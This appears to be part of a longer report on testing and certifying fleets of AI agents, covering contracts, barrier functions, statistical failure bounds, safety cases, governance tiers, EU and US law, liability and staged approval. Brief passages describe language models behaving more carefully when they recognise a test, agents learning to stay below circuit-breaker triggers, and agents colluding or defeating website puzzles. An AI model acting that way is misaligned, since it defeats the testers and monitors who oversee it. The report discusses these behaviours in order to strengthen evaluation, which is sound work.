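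Formally, a contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the set of behaviours in which the agent's assumptions hold and *G* is the set in which its promise holds. The agent satisfies the contract if all its behaviours in *A* are also in *G*. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), one contract refines another if its assumptions are no stronger and its promise is no weaker. An updated agent that satisfies a refinement of the old contract can therefore replace the old version without a new proof for the whole group. If an update makes the blue robot wait only after a signal from red, the group needs a new proof, because blue now relies on that signal.

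Circular promises can make such a proof worthless. Suppose red promises to wait if blue waits, and blue promises to wait if red waits. If both enter, they collide, but neither has broken its promise, because neither promise's condition was met. One remedy is to put the promises in order, so that blue promises to wait unconditionally and red relies on that. Another is for each robot to promise to follow the rule at the next step if both have followed it at every step so far. Then, if both follow the rule at the first step and keep their promises, both will follow it at every later step.

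Adalat and colleagues instead certify all the promises together. In outline, a program starts with every joint state in which the promises still hold, then repeatedly removes any state from which the agents' permitted actions could break a promise, until there are no more to remove. If the starting state remains, each agent can follow its own list of permitted actions without a central controller. The method needs a finite model of the environment that is accurate enough for the proof. They tested the method in six simulated environments.

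Promises can also be quantitative. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) calculates how much disturbance each part of a system can tolerate from its neighbours and still meet its own requirement. For two parts, it updates the assumptions and guarantees in turn until they match.

### Proofs for large groups

Twenty agents with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many to check one by one. A control barrier function avoids the list by measuring how much room the group has left. Let *h* be the distance to the edge of the envelope, so that *h* is positive inside and zero at the edge. The controller must keep

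d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. For the service that can handle 6,000 requests a minute, *h* is 6,000 minus the current load. If *α* is 0.1 per minute, a load of 5,000 may rise at a rate of at most 100 per minute, and a load of 5,900 at a rate of at most 10. The permitted rise shrinks to nothing at the limit, so the load never crosses it. The proof holds only if the controller can actually restrain the load that quickly.

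The largest recent results rely on monotonicity, meaning that a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used this property to certify a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. On a monotone road network, adding cars now cannot reduce congestion at the next step. If extra congestion also never makes an unsafe road safe, a tester can divide the possible states into boxes and check conditions at their edges instead of sampling the interior. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator runs then grows in proportion to the number of variables.

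This shortcut would fail for the two households that shared a power line, because their network became unsafe when one of them exported less. Alavi and colleagues note that a larger monotone system can represent a non-monotone one, but someone has to construct the larger system. The certificate is also only as reliable as the simulator used to evaluate the queries.

For very large swarms, researchers model the density of drones rather than tracking each one. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) uses this approach to develop barrier functions for swarms of thousands. In *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026), the size of the safety calculation does not depend on the number of agents, though the method is still in development. The demonstration in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) used 100 agents, far fewer than the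 theory allows. A density limit, like a cap on numbers, cannot by itself keep two particular drones apart.

Another approach divides the fleet into neighbourhoods. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the fleet as safe if every agent's neighbourhood is safe, assuming that only other agents within a certain distance affect an agent's safety. This assumption is reasonable for collisions between drones but poor for software agents, because two agents on different continents can fail together if they use the same model.

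A fleet can also satisfy a safety proof by standing still. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) therefore makes freedom from deadlock a separate requirement. Robots are in deadlock when all have stopped, their controllers give no command to move, and none has cleared the shared area. For robotaxis like those that stalled in San Francisco, the proof has to show that no car stays stopped longer than an acceptable limit, as well as that the cars keep a safe distance from each other.

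### Making a language-model agent keep a promise

All these proofs depend on a description of how an agent will respond to its situation. Language-model agents can respond differently to identical messages. Tuan and Sanyal note that this breaks an assumption of classical assume-guarantee reasoning. An instruction such as "get approval before every refund" makes the desired behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

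Software outside the model can provide the guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a program that examines each tool call, the request through which an agent acts on another system. In the paper's example, a contract requires approval before a refund and caps the amount. The program checks each refund request against the contract and the agent's earlier actions, and blocks any request that lacks approval or exceeds the cap. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict. The contract also states what the agent relies on, such as valid information from the service that authorises refunds. After a failure, the log can therefore show whether the agent broke the contract's rules or the service failed to meet its assumptions.

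Blocking can prevent a forbidden action, but it cannot make an agent perform a required one. If the contract requires a reply to every complaint, the program can confirm that a reply is missing only when the session ends. The program's counters also cover only a single session, so a fleet-wide limit on refunds needs a counter shared by all the agents. The travel company's payment gateway could keep that counter.

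When guarantees hold only most of the time, their probabilities have to be combined. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks in sequence for agents such as care robots. The robot's plan must fit its instructions and policies, current conditions must lie within its ODD, and its movements must stay safe as it carries out the plan. If each check fails in at most 1 per cent of runs, at least 97 per cent of runs pass all three, whether or not the failures are independent.

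The same sum gives only a weak guarantee for a large fleet. If each of 100 agents breaks its promise in at most 0.1 per cent of periods, all of them keep their promises in at least 90 per cent of periods. With 1,000 agents, the guaranteed minimum is zero. A stronger guarantee requires evidence about how the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues list non-independent records and multi-agent systems among their open problems.

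Tuan and Sanyal also suggest combining certified agents by taking the intersection of their envelopes. This would not produce a fleet limit, because the intersection of 1,000 identical envelopes is the same envelope, which does not limit the agents' combined total. If one agent may only read records and another may only send messages, the intersection permits neither action. Tuan and Sanyal leave a full treatment to future work.

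### Choosing which mixes to simulate

Proofs of this kind can cover a gateway but not the behaviour of a whole market of AI agents. Sifakis and colleagues argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system. They add that AI components can only be tested statistically, because nobody has a model that explains their behaviour.

Testers first choose which agents to simulate together. Ten types of agent can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 mixes of two or more types. The proportions matter too, and a fleet of 100 agents can be made up from ten types in more than 4 trillion ways.

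Testing should start with the mix of agents that the operator expects in service, then move to mixes identified as dangerous in the hazard analysis. These might include a fleet dominated by one type of agent, a fleet in which every type uses the same model, and a fleet in which the agents that absorb the others' work are idle. The tester can then look for surprises with combinatorial testing, which uses a small set of tests that includes every combination of a few factors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests this method for groups of agents.

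Six mixes can cover every pair of ten agent types. One mix contains all ten types, and the other five contain four types each. Each type appears in two of those five, and no two types appear in the same two. For any two types, there is then a mix with both, a mix with only the first, a mix with only the second, and a mix with neither. Covering every set of three types in the same way takes 12 mixes. The method works if failures depend on only two or three factors at a time, but Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has validated this assumption for systems of AI agents. Adding a few randomly chosen mixes is therefore useful, and the tester should keep them secret from the developers.

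A tester has to run each mix more than once and measure how much the results vary before concluding that one mix is safer than another. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise failure. Counting refunds is simple, but deciding whether a long negotiation was honest may require a person or another AI model. In what Richard and colleagues describe as the first benchmark of such AI judges with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing the agents' written reasoning but not their actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. For testing a fleet limit, measured totals are therefore better evidence than an AI judge's opinion.

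### Rare events and agents that adapt

A fleet that collapses once in 20,000 hours will probably get through a month of simulation without collapsing. A tester can save time by starting each run with the suspected cause. Suppose a shared data feed fails with a probability of 0.00005 an hour, and the fleet collapses in 40 of 200 simulated feed failures. The estimated rate of collapse from this cause is 0.00005 × 0.2 = 0.00001 an hour, or once in 100,000 hours. The 200 runs show how the fleet responds to a feed failure, but the tester needs other evidence for how often the feed fails.

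Another method divides a rare event into stages. Suppose a queue reaches half its limit in 1 run in 100. The tester saves those states and starts many new runs from them, and 1 in 20 of these reach 80 per cent of the limit. The tester repeats the process from there, and 1 in 10 of the new runs reach the limit. The overall probability is 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 20,000. The method works when failures build up gradually, but it can miss a collapse that starts from an apparently normal state, as when one faulty update reaches every agent.

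Recorded data helps make tests realistic, but it doesn't respond to the agents being tested. If a new purchasing agent doubles its orders in a replay of last month's market, the other buyers still do what they did last month. Shadow operation has a similar limitation. Tuan and Sanyal's bank ran its screening agent in shadow mode, where the agent processed real cases but its decisions didn't take effect. This can reveal an individual agent's mistakes, but it can't reveal feedback, because those decisions don't affect other agents.

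Agents can also adapt to the test. A learning agent may find a strategy that works only against the simulated customers. A language model may recognise an artificial scenario from details such as an empty mailbox or obviously invented names, and behave more carefully than it would in service. Developers can unintentionally fit their agents to the test by correcting them until they pass a familiar set of scenarios. The tester can change the scenarios, remove signs that they are artificial, and compare behaviour in the test with behaviour during a small, supervised deployment. A large difference would mean that the test results do not carry over to service.

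Physical tests can expose a poor simulator too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a system for grasping debris in space that had 20 formal requirements. Some appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into hardware limits on a physical test bed.

### Agent-hours and fleet-hours

If each trial fails with probability *p*, *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent.

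Suppose 500 agents run together for 60 hours without any failure. They accumulate 30,000 agent-hours, so if the agents fail independently, the upper bound on each agent's failure rate is 3/30,000, or one failure in 10,000 hours. But the fleet has run for only 60 hours, so the upper bound on the failure rate of the whole fleet is 3/60, or one failure in 20 hours.

The fleet would have to run for three years (26,280 hours) without a failure to bring the bound down to one fleet failure a year. Ten separate fleets could provide the same evidence in about 110 days if their failures were independent. If all ten receive the same faulty update at once, they provide little more evidence than one fleet. Simulated fleets can run faster and in greater numbers, but the bound then applies only to the simulation.

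The trials also have to resemble the conditions that matter. Sixty hours that start on a Monday morning include no weekend, and perhaps no public holiday or software release. The evidence is weaker still if the trials depend on one another. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and runs 20 slightly different versions of each, the calculated bound for the 1,000 trials is 0.3 per cent. But if the versions of a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 50 independent trials, for which the bound is 6 per cent.

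A tester must also count failed attempts. Suppose the fleet fails once in 20 hours on average, and the developer restarts the 60-hour test after every failure. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success even if the repairs change nothing, so the fleet is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. Counting one failure in 60 hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 20 hours to about one in 13.

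Near misses can provide information before a breach occurs. A fleet whose load never exceeded 40 per cent of capacity in 60 hours is more reassuring than one that reached 98 per cent every afternoon. But a low load does not rule out a sudden shift, so the tester should also disturb the fleet and measure how quickly it returns to a steady state.

### How trading firms and robotics researchers test

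Since 2018, the European Union has required trading firms to test an algorithm before first using it and again before any substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works in stressed markets. The firm also checks that its system communicates correctly with the exchange. It then starts live trading under preset limits on the number of products and venues, the number and value of orders, and its positions.

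In a yearly review, a trading firm tests its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Exchanges must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading and to explain how. A gradual launch is a good model for AI agents because it limits the harm from anything the tests missed. But each firm tests its own algorithm, and the rules do not require firms launching new algorithms at the same time to test them together. Doubling the message count shows whether the computers can handle the load, but not how competitors will react.

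*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method for assuring machine learning to robot swarms, and includes limits for the swarm as a whole. The adapted method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data, designing the swarm's behaviour, verifying it, and testing it in deployment. The paper's example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

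Some requirements set limits for the whole fleet. Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and fewer than five may ask a trained person for help at once. Others cover faults, for example when a tenth of the robots lose all communication or half of them have faulty wheel motors. Testers can check each requirement against a number, which they could not do with "the swarm shall be safe".

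Some of the limits are impractical to test. When a tenth of the robots lose communication, the rate of high-impact collisions must not rise by 0.1 per cent or more from a normal rate below one a day. A tester would need millions of days of data to distinguish 1 collision a day from 1.001. An absolute ceiling on collisions during such a fault would be easier to test.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had one safety engineer review the requirements and checked nearly all of them in a simulated copy of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, which is much smaller than a cloakroom for thousands of people. They had not yet worked through the entire process for even one swarm. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), uses requirements from AERoS and combines several verification methods.

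### How researchers propose to test AI agents

For office agents, Tuan and Sanyal propose tests that a program generates from a structured description of an industry's rules, roles and measures. For each rule, the program writes at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If a rule has a threshold, as when transactions above $10,000 must be reported, the program adds cases just below and just above it.

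The pilot study generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare and compared them with a checklist of 125 legal requirements. The structured method covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for a common alternative that combines invented user personalities with types of task. This lead held when two other models wrote the scenarios. However, the structured method was not significantly better, statistically, than giving a model only the agent's role and industry, which covered about 41 per cent, or giving it unstructured extracts from the same material, which covered about 45 per cent.

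Better coverage of the rules did not lead to better detection of faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in the agents, and the structured tests caught 40 per cent of them in operation, compared with 48 to 57 per cent for the other methods. These differences were not significant either. They set a 95 per cent pass rate for approval, which no agent in the pilot reached. They also want the tests to cover 95 per cent of the applicable rules, about twice what their best method achieved.

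The evaluation also has weaknesses. One AI model judged all the results, including those from scenarios it had written. One researcher designed the industry descriptions and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The pilot tested agents only one at a time.

Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices for how well they suit AI agents in military command. They found eight assumptions behind these practices that hold less well for such agents, including that a system stays the same between testing and use, and that its behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts. In one of their scenarios, three agents each write part of a military plan, covering supplies, strikes and intelligence. Each part is valid on its own, but the parts assume different timetables. The error appears only when another agent combines them, so no test of a single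 agent could find it.

Richard and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system and planting errors in the messages between agents to see which agents pass them on. Many of these methods are new, and the team did not test them in military operations. They conclude that the evidence can support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within a limited role or that software blocks certain actions, but not a broad claim that the whole system is safe.

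### Building the safety case

Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The travel company with 1,000 rebooking agents could organise its case as follows.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope covers the dangerous interactions | Hazard analysis and an inventory of shared models, data and suppliers | A shared cause that nobody listed |
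| No agent can pay a refund or buy a ticket except through the gateway | Proof of the gateway's rules and attempts to get around it | An old password that still works |
| The gateway keeps the fleet's total within the airlines' capacity | Calculation and load tests | Airlines with less capacity than expected |
| The agents do not amplify disturbances | Simulations with different mixes and deliberate shocks | Real agents that react more strongly |
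| The company can stop all the agents and finish their open tasks | A drill with the whole fleet | Too few staff at night |
| The tested fleet represents the fleet in service | Comparison of test results with a small live deployment | A new model, new customers or more agents |

The kinds of evidence support one another. If the company proves that the gateway caps total refunds, it doesn't need three years of operation to show that refunds will stay below the cap. It can focus its simulations on harms that the gateway cannot block, such as agents repeatedly offering passengers the same few seats. The drill limits the consequences if those simulations are wrong.

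The last claim is usually the weakest, because all the test results depend on it. Richard and colleagues also consider the argument from test conditions to real use the weak point for AI agents. An agent that remembers past cases may behave differently after a month even if its software has not changed. If agents share a memory, the whole fleet's behavior can change together. Running more simulations does little to strengthen this claim if they all use the same unrealistic customers.

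The company can make its safety claim easier to support by limiting it to 1,000 agents with named model versions, three named airlines and ordinary schedule changes. An unqualified claim that the fleet is safe would have to hold for any number of agents and any airline. A reviewer can compare each condition of the limited claim with the tests, and the company can have its staff handle cases outside those conditions.

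### What outside testers need from competing developers

When the agents belong to competitors, no single developer can run the most important tests, which use the real agents together. Each can test its own agent against imitations of the others, but the imitations may lack the behaviour that causes problems. Reid and colleagues identify evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of the gaps that limit other controls.

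An outside tester needs permission to run the real agents together, since a developer's terms of use might forbid it. Each developer has to supply the complete agent, including its instructions, tools and memory settings, because the underlying model may behave differently without them. The agent's version has to stay fixed during the test. The tester must also be able to reset the agent's memory between runs, because otherwise it may remember the previous run and the runs would not be independent.

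The tester also needs a record of every message and action, timestamped by a common clock. If agent A misreads a price, B repeats it and C places the order, a tester who looked only at C would blame the wrong developer. Information about shared models, suppliers and past incidents would help the tester choose which mixes of agents to test. Developers should also say how many copies they expect to deploy, because feedback depends on the number of agents.

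Developers have good reasons to hesitate, because the records could reveal trade secrets and a rival could use a bad result in its advertising. Sharing prices and strategies could also help competitors collude, which is one of the failures the test should detect. A neutral laboratory could reduce these risks by running the agents in a closed environment. It would publish the result for the group and give each developer only the records of its own agent's faults.

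Developers could keep their models on their own computers and give the laboratory remote access. This protects the models but makes it harder to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. To check, the laboratory could repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

Developers may still refuse to take part. The operator of a shared platform can require them to do so before admitting their agents, as the supplier portal's operator could for purchasing agents. The portal's operator could also provide the test environment, since it knows the portal's rules and capacity. But an operator that earns a fee on every order benefits from a favourable result, so someone else should choose the scenarios and judge the outcome.

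## Who can grant a certificate and when it lapses

A certificate has to come from a body with the authority to keep untested agents out. If nobody can do that, a laboratory's finding that agents from five companies work together safely is only advice. Which body has the authority depends on who governs the agents.

### Three tiers of authority

Reid and colleagues call their three tiers singular governance (one organisation runs every agent), federated governance (several organisations accept common rules) and open environments (no central authority). An IT department whose own agents sort requests and reset passwords falls under singular governance. Federated rules can come from mutual agreement or from a platform's terms. In 2025, for example, Swift, the interbank messaging network, ran a trial in which 13 banks tested joint fraud detection and shared patterns instead of customer data.

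| Tier | Who can measure fleet limits | Who can enforce them | What a certificate could truthfully claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation, from its own records | The organisation | This fleet, up to this size and with these versions, met these limits in these tests, and its owner can stop it |
| Federated | The platform operator or a body that the members appoint | The operator, by refusing access, and each member for its own agents | The same, but only for registered agents on this platform and only while members report changes |
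| Open | Nobody for the whole network, and each service for its own traffic | Each service at its own entrance | This agent or this service keeps to its stated limits whatever others do |

A company that runs a whole fleet can measure and stop every agent in it, but it has a stake in the result. An outside body should therefore grant the certificate, using the company's records and running its own tests. If the certificate was granted on the assumption that customers are human, it no longer describes the fleet once customers' AI assistants start contacting the company's agents.

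On a shared platform, the operator can refuse an agent's requests, much as a stock exchange can halt trading. Each member still holds the records of its own agents, so Reid and colleagues propose a common log in which members sign their entries. A signature commits the member to its version of events but does not prove that an action took place.

Reid and colleagues also want platforms to keep the trigger levels of circuit breakers secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. This conflicts with a certificate that states its limits openly. A platform could, for example, publish a limit of 6,000 requests a minute and tell only the certifier the lower rate at which it starts slowing agents down.

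### Certifying the entrances to an open network

Reid and colleagues find that open networks lack all three things a certifier would need: a list of the agents, a way to measure their combined effects and the power to stop them. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does this for self-hosted agents or can compel their owners to register. Standards for digital credentials exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal.

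Withdrawing an approval would be even harder, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents. No operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

For now, then, nobody could truthfully certify that an open network as a whole is safe. But agents usually need a service to carry out their most consequential actions, and their requests can be checked as they enter that service. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network with this information could count and cap agents' purchases without knowing what else the agents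 do. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* likewise argues for moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, where software coordinates agents' work across different systems.

A certificate for an entrance might state that a hospital's booking system accepts at most 6,000 requests a minute from agents and reserves some appointments for people who phone. That can be true whatever happens elsewhere on the internet. The owner of a single agent can also make a limited claim, such as that the agent cannot pay out more than $100 whatever messages it receives.

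Even when every entrance is certified, agents can still be uncontrolled as a group. Suppose three medicine wholesalers each accept at most 2,000 orders an hour from agents. All three can stay within their limits while agents buy 6,000 packs in an hour, more than the factories can replace in a day. Agents may also use the entrance meant for people, and Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to keep them out. Strict controls can also drive agents elsewhere. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an agent without access to ordinary payments might turn to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight and transactions are hard to reverse.

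Even so, certifying entrances is worthwhile where harm depends on access to a particular service, such as a bank, a booking system or a database of patient records. To cap a total across several services, their operators would have to share figures and agree on a common limit, which would make that part of the network a federation.

### What the current proposals would add

A memo of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It proposes action in five areas:

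- **Identify:** standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict and collusion.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

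A fleet certificate needs all of these and a named party for each. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) reports that a seminar in September, held after the workshop of 40 experts, was still considering which organisations should do what.

Hadfield and colleagues describe the most concrete design for agent identifiers, which came from another workshop in August 2026. An independent registry ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company and gives it an identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier is visible to other parties, but only the registry can link it to the owner. Another party might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists before a low-risk exchange, but could ask for the agent's profile before a large payment. The profile lists the underlying model, the tests the agent has been through and what its owner has authorised it to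 do.

The profile would show which agents share a model, so a platform could use it to set a fleet limit on how many run on any one model. Hadfield and colleagues also want AI developers to publish regular "model deployment cards" on how their models behave in use, including attempts at collusion between agents. The cards could alert a certifier to a fault before it appears in the certified fleet.

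Identifiers must still work when owners copy, split or merge their agents. Tech Policy Press suggests learning from the tracking of ships, but ships cannot be copied. Privacy protections also make fleets harder to count. The design uses "pairwise" identifiers, which normally means that each party an agent deals with sees a different one. Two platforms could not then tell that they were serving the same owner's agents, so only the registry could count a fleet across platforms.

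Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start with voluntary adoption by industry, without a new law. Voluntary registration would make honest owners easier to find, but it would not help find owners who want to hide unless important services refuse unregistered agents. An identifier also shows only who is responsible for an agent, so a fully registered fleet can still overload a hospital.

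Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a different kind of certificate, an autonomy certificate, based on how much an agent does without its user. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

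To find the level, a tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent falls short of the pass mark, the tester adds a little help, such as approving or rejecting its actions, and keeps adding help until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines the level. If a new tool or different surroundings invalidate the certificate, the developer has to renew it, though small updates might get a faster review.

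Each of these certificates describes a single agent. Feng and colleagues suggest that in a group, agents at the lowest autonomy level would all wait for instructions, while agents at the highest might communicate too little for anyone to steer them. But an agent's level does not describe the group's total demand or feedback. It also does not guarantee human control, because under Feng and colleagues' definition a user can be another AI agent. In a fleet of 500 agents certified to act only with a user's approval, other agents could give all the approvals.

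A certifier could partly fix this by including the number and types of neighbouring agents in the description of an agent's surroundings. Growth from 50 agents to 500 would then invalidate every agent's certificate. The certifier would still have to test the group before issuing new ones.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The draft technical standards have no such category either, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

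Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Arthur Cox, a law firm, includes hiring, education and critical infrastructure among the sensitive uses.

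The same draft guidelines cover systems made of several agents. Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that components which together influence a high-risk decision count as one system, including agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. An employer that uses one agent to collect applications, another to score them and a third to write the shortlist cannot avoid the rules by presenting them as three minor tools. Freshfields, another law firm, notes a narrow exception for components that are truly separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

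Agents under separate control fall outside this approach. Suppose 2,000 applicants use their own agents, and these agents all discover that certain phrases raise the employer's scores and start using them. The employer's three agents are one system, which does not include the applicants' agents. Nugteren concludes that such groups can create collective risks that no provider has a duty to assess or reduce.

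Some of the Act's duties touch on interaction. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to analyse foreseeable risks. Nugteren points out that a provider cannot test its system with every possible partner, but that interactions become harder to call unforeseeable as they become common. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own part. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities, so no authority receives all the reports. Researchers and users who notice a pattern across several companies have no formal way to report it.

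The Act helps identify who is responsible when a company assembles a fleet from other companies' products. Under the draft guidelines, a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on a provider's duties. A developer whose marketing promotes high-risk uses also cannot avoid those duties with a clause in its terms of service.

Nugteren discusses a proposal to treat highly autonomous agents as high-risk regardless of their use, and would also consider how far they act on their own initiative and which tools they can use. This would bring more agents under the Act, but none of these criteria depends on how many agents run together.

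Guidance elsewhere is voluntary. As Nugteren notes, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) recognises that one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to others. Neither this framework nor the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, creates a certificate that a regulator could withdraw.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. These powers could keep a faulty model out of thousands of agents at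 once, but they apply to models and their developers, not to how many agents from different companies may use one market or hospital.

### When compliant agents cause harm together

Suppose a hospital's booking system can handle 6,000 requests a minute, and five companies' agents are each allowed to send it 1,500. One morning they all do, the 7,500 requests crash the system, and a patient misses an urgent appointment. Each company's requests were necessary for the crash, because without them only 6,000 would have arrived, which the system could have handled.

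With a sixth company, the total is 9,000, and the system would still have crashed if any one of the six had been absent. A court that asks only whether the harm would have happened without a particular company would find that each of the five companies caused the smaller overload, but that none of the six caused the larger one. Courts have other tests for such cases, but a claimant usually has to show that somebody acted wrongly, and every company kept within its limit.

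The party most likely at fault is whoever allowed five companies to send 1,500 requests each to a system that could take only 6,000 in total. A certificate should therefore name the party responsible for keeping the companies' combined shares within the system's capacity. An open network may have no such party, and the patient may have nobody to sue.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive helps with part of the problem. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts deciding whether the software was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Companies responsible for the same damage can be held jointly liable. But the patient would still have to show that at least one product was defective. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but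 the crash came from requests that the companies intended to send.

Finding the cause is difficult even when one agent made a mistake. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of failures and the exact step in 14.2 per cent. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but in the hospital example no agent is faulty.

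Members of a shared platform can settle much of this in advance, for example by agreeing to divide the cost of a crash in proportion to the requests each company sent in the minute before it. Insurance can cover part of the loss, but an insurer with 500 customers on one model may face 500 claims after one bad update, so it too needs to know which models its customers use.

Some lawmakers would go further and let agents operate companies that can sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering such a law. They point out that existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for their agents, and that owners could use the new companies to escape liability. The hospital's patient could not collect damages from an agent-run company with no assets.

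### Approving a fleet in stages

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could treat a general-purpose agent somewhat like an apprentice, gathering evidence about it as it works instead of relying on a single assessment at the start. They add that an AI cannot answer for its mistakes as an apprentice can, so a person or company must still answer for them.

Utah is trying a version of this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

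If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 3 per cent. After 500 without one, it is 0.6 per cent. Both bounds apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the earlier ones and the AI stays the same. Utah's stages are based on the number of patients treated so far, which suits a system that handles each patient separately. A fleet certificate also has to be based on how many agents run at once.

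On a hypothetical freight exchange, haulage companies' agents bid for loads. The exchange wants to admit 500 agents, and an independent certifier lets it start with 50. To measure feedback, the exchange releases a small batch of extra loads and divides the final price movement by the initial one. The result is 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the multiplier of the feedback loop. The certificate caps *g* at 0.6.

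Suppose the true value of *g* is 0.05 with 50 agents and grows in proportion to their number. The ratio is then about 1.05. If the exchange can measure the ratio only to within 0.05, *g* could be anything from almost 0 to 0.09. For 500 agents, that range becomes almost 0 to 0.93, so the full fleet might barely affect a disturbance or might magnify it 14 times. The test with 50 agents therefore cannot justify approving 500, but the certifier can allow 100, because *g* would then be at most 0.19.

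At 100 agents, the same measurement error leaves a worst case of 0.69 for the full fleet, which is still above the ceiling, but at 200 it falls to 0.58, just under it. These predictions assume that feedback grows in proportion to the number of agents, which may be wrong if some agents react only to large price movements. The certifier therefore adds a stage at 350 agents, where *g* should be between 0.29 and 0.40. A higher result would mean that feedback is growing faster than the fleet.

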